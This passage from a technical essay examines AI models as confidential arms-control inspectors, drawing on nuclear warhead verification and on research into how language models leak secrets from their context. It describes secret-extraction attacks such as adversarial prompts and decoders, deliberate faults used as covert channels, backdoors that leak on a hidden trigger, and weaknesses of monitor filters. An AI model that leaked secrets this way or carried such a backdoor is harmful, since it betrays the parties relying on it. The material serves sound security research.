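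Rowstron tested the prototype on the published code of 21 computer science papers. The tests simulated the sealed hardware, and the auditing model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, ran on Google's own servers. Two of the five questions were about whether the code matched a paper. The other three were more subjective, such as whether an average programmer would call the code "production quality". When Rowstron repeated the audit with a randomly chosen wrong paper, the system correctly answered no to both matching questions every time. The wrong paper should have made little difference to the subjective answers, but 18 of those 63 changed. Rowstron puts the change at under 20%, which is consistent with counting all 105 answers to the five questions, but 29% of the subjective answers changed.

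According to Rowstron, the answers that changed seemed to be the borderline ones, and he advises people to read the full explanation instead of relying on the single word. B can have an explanation without breaking the limit because its own model writes it. That model plans a series of small questions, receives one of the four words for each, and summarises the results. In the audit of the prototype's own code, it asked eight questions to check whether the code did what the paper described, then wrote a detailed paragraph. However long that paragraph is, it can give B at most 16 bits of new information about the code. An earlier audit of this kind showed that a draft of the paper described limits on questions that Rowstron hadn't yet programmed.

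The parties can also permit standard reasons, such as the 15 in the table. If the inspector may also name one of 100 logs as evidence, there are 1,501 possible outputs and the limit rises from 4 bits to 10.6. A 50-token explanation in the model's own words could reveal about 830 bits. A standard reason such as "unreported training run" gives A something specific to answer, but it can't describe a kind of violation that nobody foresaw.

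### Red and green lights

Nuclear arms-control researchers have worked on instruments that output a single bit since the 1990s. Past treaties between the United States and Russia mostly counted missiles and bombers, which are easier to inspect than warheads. To confirm that a country is dismantling real warheads, inspectors need to measure objects whose shape and composition are secret. An information barrier, such as CIVET, takes these measurements and shows inspectors only a green light for a pass or a red light for a failure.

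*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) describes two methods of verifying warheads. In the attribute method, the two sides agree on a few unclassified properties for the inspectors to check, such as whether an item contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a system that checked for plutonium, its minimum mass and its mix of isotopes. The inspectors don't need a real warhead for comparison, but the host, the country that owns the warheads, knows the thresholds and can build a fake that just meets them.

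The template method compares each item with a reference warhead that the inspectors already believe to be genuine, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. To pass, a fake has to match the reference in everything the instrument measures. The method can also distinguish different types of warhead and show whether someone has removed material. However, a measurement detailed enough to do this would reveal much more about the design if it leaked.

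Both the host and the inspectors have reason to distrust the instrument. The host fears that it might store or transmit the measurements and insists on checking it beforehand, which is called certification. The instrument usually stays with the host between inspections, and the host could have altered it to show a green light for anything. The inspectors therefore have to confirm that it still works as designed, which is called authentication. Each side would have even less reason to trust an instrument that the other had brought.

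Modern electronics make both checks very hard. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) write in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that a digital barrier is likely to contain chips with millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to show. Cankaya mentions chips that were sabotaged during manufacture by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon. They had no extra circuits and a normal layout, so even an electron microscope could hardly detect the change. Some researchers have therefore proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose parts are larger and simpler.

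Allowing only a few fixed answers limits what the green and red lights can reveal, but it doesn't limit what could leak through a hidden radio transmitter or a memory chip that an inspector carries home. An AI inspector has the same problem on a larger scale because it needs far more complex hardware.

### A warhead test that gives a flat reading

In 2012, Glaser and colleagues proposed not recording the secret measurement at all. They explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. If they all match, Alice pours one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals are equal, the bags held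 the same number of marbles. If Alice had prepared one unequal pair to cheat, it would have had only a 1/10 chance of escaping Bob's check.

For warheads, a beam of neutrons replaces the marbles. Dense parts of the warhead stop more neutrons, so an array of detectors behind it would normally record an image of the inside. Glaser and colleagues suggested starting each detector at a secret random number and keeping only the last few binary digits of the count. With three digits, a detector that starts at 5 and registers 4 ends at (5 + 4) mod 8 = 1. Every final value from 0 to 7 is equally likely whatever the warhead contributes, so one array reveals nothing. The detectors start at the same secret values for the reference warhead and the inspected item, and the inspectors subtract one set of results from the other. If the two objects match, only random noise remains. In a computer simulation,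 the subtraction revealed that 800 grams of plutonium were missing.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) describes a simpler version. The host secretly preloads the detectors with a negative image of the reference warhead, so that a genuine item brings every detector to the same total. Suppose the agreed total is 5,000. Where the warhead lets 3,000 neutron counts through, the host preloads 2,000, and where it lets 4,200 through, the host preloads 800. The inspectors see about 5,000 on every detector. If someone has removed material, so that 3,300 counts get through at the first position instead of 3,000, the total there will be 5,300. Random variation in a count of 5,000 is typically about 71, the square root of 5,000, so the extra 300 stands out.

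The size of the random variation must not reveal anything either. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. If the preload were exactly 2,000 each time, only the other 3,000 counts would vary, so the total would have a variance of 3,000. After many inspections, the inspectors could work out the warhead's contribution from that variance. The host therefore creates the preload with neutrons too, which adds a variance of 2,000 and brings the total variance to 5,000 at every position.

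The inspectors could therefore produce the whole reading themselves by drawing random numbers from a Poisson distribution with an average of 5,000. Cryptographers call such a procedure a simulator. Counting the possible answers can overstate what a reading reveals. By that count, a single detector that can show any total from 0 to 10,000 might reveal up to 13 bits, but in this test it reveals nothing about a genuine warhead, because the probabilities of the totals are the same for every design.

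A cheating host could present a fake warhead with a matching preload. To guard against this, the inspectors randomly choose which set of detectors goes behind which object. With one reference warhead and one fake, the host has a 50% chance that the fake gets its own preload. Slides by Glaser (2015) give the inspectors' confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five, when the host's chance of avoiding detection is down to 1 in 32.

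### The experiments

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues carried out the test at Princeton with two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel instead of a warhead (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016). Their detectors were glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of a liquid ready to boil, with no electronics that either side could tamper with. A neutron that interacted with a droplet could turn it into a visible bubble, and the researchers counted the bubbles in photographs.

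The experimenters placed seven detectors behind each arrangement of cubes and added up the results of ten exposures, aiming for about 1,191 bubbles per detector. They then scored how far the seven totals strayed from a flat reading. A genuine item should score about 7. The P-value in the table is the probability that a genuine item would, by chance, score at least as high as the arrangement tested.

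| Object behind the detectors | Score | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 0.474 |
| Left and right swapped | 453.4 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added or removed | 132.7 and 87.8 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 0.013 |

The test easily detected the larger changes. It would catch the aluminium cube only if the two sides agreed to reject items with P-values somewhat above 0.01. At a threshold of 0.05, one genuine item in 20 would also fail. Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such small differences.

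They also calculated the odds for a larger inspection, with one reference and nine other items. The host's best strategy is to fake all nine items and prepare nine matching preloads, plus one genuine preload. The host escapes if the inspectors happen to use the genuine preload for the reference, which has a 1 in 10 chance. Otherwise, at least one item has the wrong preload. If a mismatch passes the test 10% of the time, the host's chance of escape is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. More rounds would reduce it.

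The reading is flat only if the host's preload matches the item. Otherwise, the differences form a partial image that shows the inspectors something about the design. Philippe and colleagues consider this a useful deterrent to cheating. But an honest host that makes a mistake with a preload also exposes its secrets, whereas a working information barrier would show only a red light. The experiment had a small flaw of this type, because random errors in the host's own image of the reference could leak information over many inspections unless the host took that image with a much longer exposure.

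Other researchers hide the measurement with a foil. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) reports a test at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that used the distinctive radiation from each isotope. The host adds a foil that contains the same isotopes as the warhead, in amounts the inspectors don't know, and the instrument records the combined signal. The inspectors can compare this signal with the one from the reference, but they can't separate the warhead's part from the foil's. Engel and Danagoulian (2019) showed in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* that neutrons could be used similarly to check isotopes and shape together. A foil doesn't hide a number as perfectly as the random starting values of 2012, which wrap around from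 7 to 0, because the warhead can't contain more of an isotope than the warhead and foil contain together.

Kowitt and colleagues combined a foil with an information barrier that has no digital logic. Its circuit has about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, that are large enough for both sides to X-ray or take apart. Each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies. Slower neutrons reach the detector later, so a neutron's arrival time indicates its energy. A capacitor charges at a steady rate after each pulse of neutrons, and its voltage serves as a clock. When the voltage is outside the agreed range, the circuit sends the detector's signal to ground before anything can record it. A row of lights shows how many neutrons arrived while the voltage was within the range.

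The inspectors see only the counts for two agreed time windows, and the foil stops them from working out the design from those counts. Only 15 components handle the raw signal. The researchers tested the circuit at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, using plates of highly enriched uranium in place of a genuine warhead and depleted uranium in place of a fake, and it distinguished the two. They didn't solve how to authenticate the detector, power supply and cables, and they acknowledge that someone could still substitute a malicious component during manufacture or shipping.

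### An agreed format for AI inspections

Cankaya's design applies an information barrier to AI data centres. B picks some of the traffic hashes at random, and A must put the matching records into a sealed evaluation environment inside A's own facility. Computers there check the records against the hashes, repeat the AI calculations described in the records, and look for violations. The environment releases its result in a format both sides agreed in advance. The result might be just the hashes B asked about if everything is in order, or it could point to the hashes of suspicious records if not.

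The exact format of the answer makes a large difference to how much it can reveal. Suppose B picks 1,000 hashes. If the environment may name at most one suspicious record, there are 1,001 possible results, so the answer can reveal about 10 bits. If it may name up to three, the limit is about 27 bits. If it may name any number, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible results, and a hostile computer could send B 1,000 bits, enough for nearly four 256-bit keys.

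An evaluation environment can check some rules much as a nuclear inspector would. Comparing a running AI model with a list of approved models resembles the template method, and checking a training run against a size limit resembles the attribute method. Cankaya expects to need AI inspectors for questions of judgement, such as whether a model's outputs are evidence of a forbidden use. The flat-reading test doesn't work for these questions, because it needs a genuine reference object that the inspected item should match.

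Nobody can build a language model from 500 components that both sides can take apart, so Cankaya uses inspectable parts only for the connections. These include fused glass fibres that split a beam of light and devices that let light through in only one direction. At least three separate sets of computers, including one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party, run the calculations on the same inputs and must agree before a result leaves. A's equipment then converts the result from light into an electrical signal and back, and sends it on at a random time or in a batch with others. This removes any message that B's computer might have hidden in the timing or in the light itself. B's computer gets a copy of what A's equipment sent, so it can check that A didn't change the result.

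B's computer can still send one hidden signal by giving a wrong output on purpose. The outputs then disagree, no result appears, and B learns one bit from the failure. Cankaya proposes an investigation if the number of such faults exceeds a set limit. By the same arithmetic as for false alarms, B's computer can add at most 9.7 bits to what B learns if an investigation starts at the second fault in 40 inspections and no more results come out until it ends.

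Some faults will be accidental, because different processors round numbers differently, and a tiny difference could change an AI inspector's verdict when the evidence is closely balanced. Cankaya thinks the computers can avoid this by reproducing each other's arithmetic exactly. If they can't, they will disagree more often in borderline cases, so a missing result will be a hint that A was close to the limit. The two sides would also need a procedure for deciding whether each fault was an accident or an attack. Cankaya regards this procedure as partly political and has not yet designed it. He also leaves open how much leakage from faults and retries a treaty should accept, but warns that even a few bits could matter, because B's computers would be working directly on A's models and customer data.

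## Training a model to keep secrets

A limit on the number of answers caps how many bits an inspector can reveal, but the model's behaviour determines which bits, so the parties would want a model that keeps secrets well. AI companies train for this as part of alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers and users want. A model trained this way usually refuses when someone asks for a secret. The same-answer rule is stricter because it requires the probabilities of the model's outputs to stay nearly the same whatever the secret is, even in answers unrelated to it.

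### Secrets in ordinary answers

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested how far models fall short of this. They describe the attack as a predicate inference game, where a predicate is any statement that is either true or false of the secret data:

1. A challenger puts secret data into a model's context.
2. The attacker sends k requests from a permitted set and reads the replies.
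3. The attacker guesses whether the statement is true.

The attacker knows which model it faces and can practise on the public version beforehand. It puts secrets of its own into the context, collects the replies, and learns how they differ depending on whether the statement is true. In the game, it picks the answer under which the replies it received are most likely. It sees only text, as any customer would. B could prepare for an inspection in the same way, by running the inspector's model on invented records.

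The main experiment used eight proprietary models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each model's instructions contained a random secret number that was one, two, four or eight digits long, and told the model never to reveal, hint at or encode it. The researchers then made 18 kinds of ordinary request, such as for a recipe, a trivia quiz or a list of random numbers. For each model and secret length, they drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten replies per secret to each request. They trained decoders on most of these replies and tested them on the rest. Most of the decoders were small language models that read a reply and predicted the digits of the secret.

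The eight models refused all 160 direct requests for the secret. The decoders still recovered one-digit secrets every time from six of the models, and two-digit secrets every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, they recovered the whole number in 44% of cases from Gemini and 82% from Opus. The Opus rate rose from 44% to 82% when the attacker began choosing each request based on the digits it had already guessed. With eight digits, the best decoder got 41% of Gemini's digits right, compared with 10% by chance.

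GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked much less. Fairoze and colleagues report that both stayed at chance for secrets of four digits or more, although Grok 4.1 Fast still revealed the first digit of an eight-digit secret more than 30% of the time.

Lists of random numbers revealed the most. With two-digit secrets, the decoders could detect nothing in creative writing or conversation. But a secret number can also affect the meaning and length of a reply. In a separate test, six of the models answered 178 real chatbot requests with a one-digit secret in the context, and the researchers deleted every digit from the replies. A decoder that used the meaning of the remaining sentences still identified Opus's secret in 61% of 80 test cases. For GPT-5.4, the best clue was the length of the reply, which identified the secret in 41% of cases.

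Another experiment is closer to an inspection, because the secrets were facts in ordinary language. The researchers gave Opus random selections from 15 facts about one invented person and had it write messages for everyday tasks. A trained classifier read each message and guessed whether a given fact had been in the context. Its advantage, meaning the share of present facts it flagged minus the share of absent facts it flagged, was 0.319. A language model that only looked for the fact in the text scored 0.058. In one case, Opus wrote an email about a change in the person's productivity at work. The email never mentioned the person's reading, but the classifier detected that the context had named two books about adoption.

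The classifier was often wrong about individual facts. It flagged about 64% of the present facts but also about 32% of the absent ones. If a fact had a 50% chance of being present, a flag would raise that chance to about 67%. The text-reading model flagged 8.2% of the present facts and 2.4% of the absent ones. When the researchers adjusted the classifier to flag the same share of absent facts, it flagged 14.0% of the present ones.

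### How avoiding a secret gives it away

Fairoze and colleagues suspect that the instruction to protect the number causes much of the leakage. A model that avoids a value lets an observer infer it from its absence. The researchers call this effect suppression.

Suppose a model names random numbers from 00 to 99 but never names the secret one, and the other 99 are equally likely. An observer can simply wait until 99 different numbers have appeared, because the one still missing must be the secret. When k of the 99 have yet to appear, each draw has a k/99 chance of producing one of them, so the next new number takes 99/k draws on average. The whole wait is therefore

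99 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/99) ≈ 510 draws

on average, or about 26 lists of 20 numbers. The observer makes progress long before that. After 200 draws, only about 14 numbers are still missing on average, including the secret. The model would reveal nothing if it named the secret as often as any other number, but an instruction never to output the secret forbids this.

The researchers measured suppression as

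1 − (how often the model names the secret) / (how often it would do so by chance)

so a model that never names the secret scores 1, and a model that names it at the chance rate scores 0. Across the eight models, those with more suppression also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. This mostly reflects the gap between the leaky models and the resistant ones. Opus suppressed its secrets slightly less than GPT-5.4 did and still leaked more.

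Two further tests give better support. In the first, the researchers put other numbers of the same length into the context, and the decoders could recover only the protected one. In the second, they varied how forcefully they told the model to keep the secret. The table shows the share of digits in two-digit secrets that a decoder identified, where chance is 10%.

| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
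|---|---|---|---|
| Long, formal confidentiality policy | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| Standard instruction | 43% | 42% | 70% |
| "Keep it private" | 5% | 17% | 69% |
| A line in a file of personal notes | 4% | 8% | 66% |

For Opus and GPT-5.4, a stronger demand for secrecy made the secret easier to recover. Under every wording, Gemini avoided its secret almost completely but still leaked it. The decoder had practised only on the standard instruction, so it may have done badly on the milder ones partly because they were unfamiliar. But Opus and GPT-5.4 also showed very little suppression under the milder instructions, as the hypothesis predicts.

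Holtzman and West found a similar effect in stories. Up to 79% of the time, a second model that read two stories could pick the one whose writer had been hiding a particular word. One writer with the secret "violin" never used the word but described a slender stringed instrument made of amber-coloured wood. When the researchers told the writers to avoid every theme and image connected with the word, the second model tended to pick the wrong story. A model that expected this avoidance recovered part of the signal.

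Suppression probably does not fully explain the leakage, since it is hard to see how avoiding a digit could by itself make sentences without any digits so revealing. Training also seems to matter. OLMo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of training. A decoder started with 6.64 bits of uncertainty about a two-digit secret. It had 2.91 bits left after reading the earliest version's output and 1.37 bits after reading the last version's. Turning the model into an assistant therefore increased the leakage, although the earliest version already leaked much of the information.

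The experiments favour the attacker in several ways. The decoder needs the secret's length, and the instructions have to single out a particular value to protect. The figures for the eight models are the attacker's best results across all requests and decoders. In the two-digit test, the decoders were trained on every value they were later tested on, which any attacker can do when there are only 100 values. The results describe eight models as of April 2026, and the memory result comes from one model and one user profile.

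A rival state could meet many of these conditions in an inspection. Practising on Opus cost about $134 for two-digit secrets and $5,000 for four-digit ones. If A gave the inspector a list of secrets to protect, it would single out values in the way that leads to suppression. A one-word verdict gives B hardly anything to analyse, far less than a written explanation does. Fairoze and colleagues also showed that an attacker can recover much longer secrets, including entire US Social Security numbers, by designing requests to draw them out.

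Researchers have suggested training a model until its output no longer depends on the protected value. If the secret is a two-digit code, developers could train the model to name all 100 numbers equally often. Nobody can list all the alternatives to a secret in ordinary language, and the researchers leave open whether training on enough examples would carry over to new ones.

### Training for contextual privacy

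Most privacy training has the more modest aim of teaching a model what belongs in a message to a particular person. It draws on contextual integrity, the theory that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting. In a typical test, researchers give an AI assistant someone's emails and personal notes, ask it to write to a landlord or an employer, and check whether the message contains anything inappropriate.

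A model can pass such a test by saying very little, so developers also have to reward useful answers. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that models leaked less when they first reasoned about what was appropriate to share, but they also became less helpful. Its method, CI-RL, therefore raises a model's reward for including the facts a task needs and lowers it for including forbidden facts.

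Simple word matching misses a lot, and people disagree about what is appropriate. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,516 judgements from 599 people about pairs of AI responses. Two people who judged the same response agreed about 78% of the time on whether it leaked. The researchers then trained small models with rewards from an AI judge that could read what people had written about other responses to the same task. The table gives results on 200 test scenarios. Unlike the small models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had an extra instruction to protect privacy.

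| Model | Leaked something sensitive | Left out something needed | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.5% | 17.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.8% | 16.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B after training | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

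The training roughly halved the leak rates of both small models, but they still leaked in more than a quarter of the scenarios. These rates would be lower in everyday use, because Tamber and colleagues kept only scenarios in which AI models had already leaked. With a different reward, Nemotron's leak rate fell slightly further, to 27.8%, but 62.4% of the time it left out something that was needed.

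*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain et al., 2026) found the same trade-off in conversations between two AI agents. Qwen3-4B passed on 46% of the facts its task required and 4.7% of the inappropriate ones. Llama 3.1 8B leaked only 0.8% of the inappropriate facts but passed on just 25% of the required ones. None of the seven models tested shared a high proportion of the required facts while leaking little. Leakage also rose as much as threefold when a conversation went from one turn to six, so an inspector that B can question at length is riskier than one that gives a single verdict.

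### Training on pairs of worlds

An agent can keep a fact out of its messages and still reveal it through its actions. In *AgentTell* (2026), AI agents used websites after learning something private. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote a note to itself that it would not share the secret, and in 784 of these its actions revealed the secret anyway. One agent noted that it would not tell a new site which subscription plan the user had, then opened the site's guide to that plan. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) found much less leakage. It compared 244 pairs of runs that differed only in a private fact, which neither run disclosed. A simple classifier told the two runs apart 50.2% of the time at the first point measured, 56.6% at a later one and 50.0% at the last. The paper attributes the 56.6% to how its data was assembled. The classifier used only 33 general features of each run, so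 a more capable observer might have detected more.

*It Takes Two* (2026) sets a goal that would cover this kind of leak, which is that a model's outputs should have the same probabilities whether or not the forbidden facts are in its context. But when the researchers trained a model directly towards that goal, it began to leave out facts that the task needed. Rewarding discretion and completeness separately worked better. With this method, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers that contained everything needed and nothing forbidden rose from 26% to 57%. On a different test, with an agent that used tools, the leak rate fell only from 41% to 32%.

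*Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) came closest to training for the same-answer rule. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to shop in a simulated store whose sales assistant asked about the customer's circumstances. Each task came in two versions, or twin worlds, with the same request but different private details. For example, a customer wanted cheap gardening gloves in both versions, but had a collapsed pension fund in one and a small side business in the other. A second model read everything visible to the store and estimated how strongly it pointed to the true version. The shopping model's reward was its success at the task minus a penalty based on this estimate.

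In the harder version of the store, a separate model could tell the twin worlds apart about 90% of the time before the training and 52% afterwards, which is close to chance. The agent's success rate rose from 59% to 84%. Training for success alone raised it slightly more, to 88%, but made the worlds distinguishable about 95% of the time. The researchers also tried penalising the agent only when an AI judge caught it mentioning something private. An observer could still tell the worlds apart about 75% of the time, because the agent had learned to use vaguer phrases that carried the same information. The method worked less well when the agent wrote personal messages, where the observer's accuracy fell from 80% to 60%.

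Developers could train an inspector on similar pairs of invented records. The shopping agent never needed the private details, but an inspector must use the size of A's training run to reach its verdict. The two records in each pair would therefore need the same correct verdict, as sizes 2 and 12 have. For a loosely worded question, the developers would have to leave out pairs on which competent judges might disagree, so the training would not cover borderline sites.

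He and colleagues note that their measurements are lower bounds, since a better observer might still tell the worlds apart. Their sales assistant also asked only a scripted question, whereas B would be a determined opponent. *Loyal Agents* (2026) argues that contextual norms don't capture the threat from someone who probes for information to use against the agent's client. *It Takes Two* leaves adversarial instructions to future work.

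Later training can also undo good behaviour. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, trained several older models on 3,000 harmless conversations in which an office assistant used whatever information it had without asking. The models' accuracy on a test of contextual privacy fell by an average of 70%. It hardly changed when the assistant in the conversations asked for permission first. Even training on real customer-support conversations, which contained nothing malicious, reduced accuracy by 17% to 19%, while scores on standard tests of safety and general ability stayed about the same. The parties would therefore have to test an inspector's confidentiality again after every update, however small. Attestation can at least confirm that the model they tested is the one in use.

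### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose testers run an inspector on 10,000 independently chosen sets of invented records and find no leak. If the true leak rate on such records were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% whenever p is more than about 3 in 10,000. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the leak rate on such records is at most about 3 in 10,000. In general, n tests without a leak give an upper limit of about 3/n at the same confidence level.

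Cryptographers often aim for a failure probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. To establish this by testing, the parties would need about 3.3 trillion tests (3 × 2⁴⁰) without a failure. At one test per second, that would take more than 100,000 years.

Repetition is far more effective in the three-colouring proof with 20 edges, because every round has at least a 1/20 chance of exposing a cheater. After 541 rounds, the cheater's chance of escaping detection is below 2⁻⁴⁰. Tests of a language model have no guaranteed minimum chance of exposing a leak. A leak that occurs only in unusual circumstances may have almost no chance of appearing in any test.

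The 3/n limit applies only to records like those in the test. If B's intelligence service had secretly built the model, it could have made the inspector leak only when the records contain a particular 64-bit number. The chance that 10,000 random tests would include that number is less than one in a thousand trillion, but B might be able to slip it into A's records. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant hidden behaviour that no efficient test will find. A cryptographic proof covers every input, including any chosen by an adversary, but it depends on assumptions and on correct software.

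Testers also have to recognise leaks. A tester who checked only whether a model stated the secret would have found no leaks in any of the eight models' responses to the 160 direct requests in the number experiment. A guesser that tries to tell two secrets apart can catch subtler leaks, but if it is right in exactly half of 10,000 trials, its true accuracy could still be 51%, which would mean an ε of at least 0.02. Halving this margin of error takes four times as many trials, so measuring an ε as small as 2⁻⁴⁰ would take about 5 × 10²⁴ trials, and the result would still apply only to that guesser.

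Fixed answers make testing much more informative. If the inspector's only possible answers are "within the limit" and "over it", testers don't need a guesser. They can run the inspector repeatedly on two sets of records that should get the same verdict and compare how often the verdict is "over it". The difference between the two rates is the distance in the same-answer rule for that pair. If the model makes no random choices, one run on each set is enough. After 10,000 random pairs without a mismatch, the testers could conclude that at most about 3 in 10,000 such pairs get different verdicts.

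### The comparison with human inspectors

Nobody can prove that a human inspector will keep secrets either, but states have relied on human inspectors for decades. A government can check an inspector's background, demand an oath and threaten prison, but none of this gives a figure for how much the inspector will reveal. Nobody could establish even the 3-in-10,000 limit for a person, though that limit seems weak compared with cryptography. An inspector who has seen 20 practice sites remembers them at the next one and probably knows they are only practice. A model can start from the same state every time, so testers can change a single fact in the records and see whether the verdict changes.

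The parties can also erase the model's working memory after an inspection, which leaves B with the verdict and whatever escaped through side channels. But a human inspector remembers what he or she saw, and B can ask about it for years. Iraq feared this kind of leak when it objected that the United States would use what inspectors had seen.

Some of these advantages also help an attacker. B can practise on thousands of copies of a model to learn what the model's wording gives away, but can't do this with a particular person. If every site uses the same model as its inspector, one hidden flaw exposes them all, whereas a team of people from different countries is unlikely to share a single weakness. The threat of punishment may deter a human inspector, but if the inspector is a model, only the people who built or chose it can be punished.

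A's choice depends largely on how the inspector would report. If the inspector may answer only "within the limit" or "over it", and A wipes the machine afterwards while both sides watch, there is a firm cap on what the answers can reveal even if the inspector's training has failed. No such cap is possible with a human inspector. If the inspector may write a page of explanation, A has to rely on the inspector's training, much as it would rely on a person's discretion.

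## Output filters, information-flow rules and added noise

If an inspector is allowed to write explanations, the parties will want protection in case its training fails. They can filter its answers before release, restrict which data may reach B with rules enforced outside the model, or add random noise to what it reports.

### A model, a monitor and a paraphraser

Duddu and He combined training with filtering in their prototype, the Trusted Model Environment, which runs entirely inside a TEE. They tried it on three tasks. In the first, B asks questions about a document that A holds. In the second, several parties find out which categories their private collections have in common. In the third, the model uses A's database to answer B's question.

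Each answer goes through up to three steps:

1. A model with extra training against leaks drafts the answer.
2. A monitor, which is a second language model, checks whether the draft reveals any item on a list of secrets.
3. If the monitor finds nothing, the environment releases the draft unchanged. Otherwise, a paraphrasing model rewrites it to remove the secret and any indirect description of it.

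The training method is called latent adversarial training. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. During training, an artificial adversary slightly alters these numbers in whatever way makes the model most likely to reveal a secret. The training then adjusts the model to keep the secret despite the interference. It also penalises changes in the model's other behaviour, so that the model stays useful.

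Longer answers take longer to write, so the timing of an answer could reveal, for example, how many categories the parties share. Duddu and He therefore make the model generate a fixed number of tokens, 48 for a single question, and pad shorter answers. In the database task, the model hides its access pattern by reading every record in the same order and taking a short note on each. An observer who guessed the relevant record from the access pattern was right 63% of the time with ordinary retrieval and 5% with the full scan. The scan takes too long for databases of more than about 100,000 records.

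The TEE also signs a record of each step, including the monitor's decision and any rewriting, so the parties can check that no answer bypassed the filter.

For the question-answering task, the researchers took 250 documents from a reading-comprehension benchmark and kept 100 for the final test. The secrets were the names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers that Presidio, a Microsoft program, found in each document. Some questions were ordinary. Adversarial questions used known tricks, such as posing as a developer debugging the system. Indirect questions asked the model to describe a secret or spell it out. The table gives the share of answers that leaked a secret when the model was Ministral-8B.

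| Type of leak | Protection | Ordinary questions | Adversarial questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | None | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Verbatim | Training | 9% | 18% | 18% |
| Verbatim | Training and filter | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Verbatim or semantic | None | 1% | 100% | 64% |
| Verbatim or semantic | Training | 12% | 20% | 21% |
| Verbatim or semantic | Training and filter | 2% | 3% | 2% |

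The training greatly reduced leaks under attack, but it made the model leak more often when answering ordinary questions. With another model, gemma-2-9b, the training raised verbatim leakage for indirect questions about the database from 61% to 89%. The filter kept every leak rate at or below 5% across all three tasks and three models.

The protection modestly reduced accuracy. Ministral's question-answering score fell from 0.637 to 0.624, where 1 is perfect, and its accuracy on unrelated general questions fell from 62.5% to 57.2%. The largest drop was in gemma's score for finding shared categories, which fell from 0.778 to 0.638.

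The filter also takes much longer than the model. Ministral needed 1.9 seconds to draft an answer, the monitor needed 8.6 seconds to check it, and the paraphraser needed 29.4 seconds to rewrite it. An answer that passed the check was ready after about 10 seconds, and a rewritten one after about 40. The fixed number of tokens applies only to the first model, so it doesn't hide this difference. If B can time the answers, B can tell when the monitor has found a secret in the draft, unless the operator delays answers so that they all take the same total time.

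### The limits of filtering

The leak rates cover only the secrets that Presidio found, so Duddu and He call them a lower bound on the true leakage. If Presidio missed an item, the training did not protect it and the monitor did not check for it. A list of names, places and dates would not include A's training method or the fault in A's cooling system.

The researchers also dropped every question whose correct answer overlapped with a secret, so the model could answer all the remaining questions without using the secrets. An inspector has a harder job because its verdict depends on a secret, the size of A's training run.

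Semantic leaks are hard to count. Duddu and He used one model, Qwen3-8B, as the monitor, the paraphraser and the judge that checked the released answers for leaks. They chose it because it came from a different company than the three models under test. But if the monitor fails to detect a disguised secret, the judge will probably miss it too, because both are the same model. Fairoze and colleagues found that a trained classifier detected facts that a text-reading model mostly missed.

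A better monitor could still examine only one answer, whereas the same-answer rule compares the answers for different records. In the defence example, no filter would block the words "over it", even though a false alarm reveals the defence work.

A filter that has the list of secrets can also become a source of leaks. If a filter works only from the draft Y and produces the released answer Z, information theory guarantees that

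I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where X is the secret records. The filter can remove information about the records but can't add any. The guarantee fails if the filter also has access to X. Suppose it removes A's true size, 11, wherever it appears, but leaves other numbers alone. B could ask the inspector to end its answers with each number from 1 to 16 in turn, and the one that disappears would be A's size. A filter that removed every number would not have this problem, because its decisions would not depend on the secret.

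### Labels and noninterference

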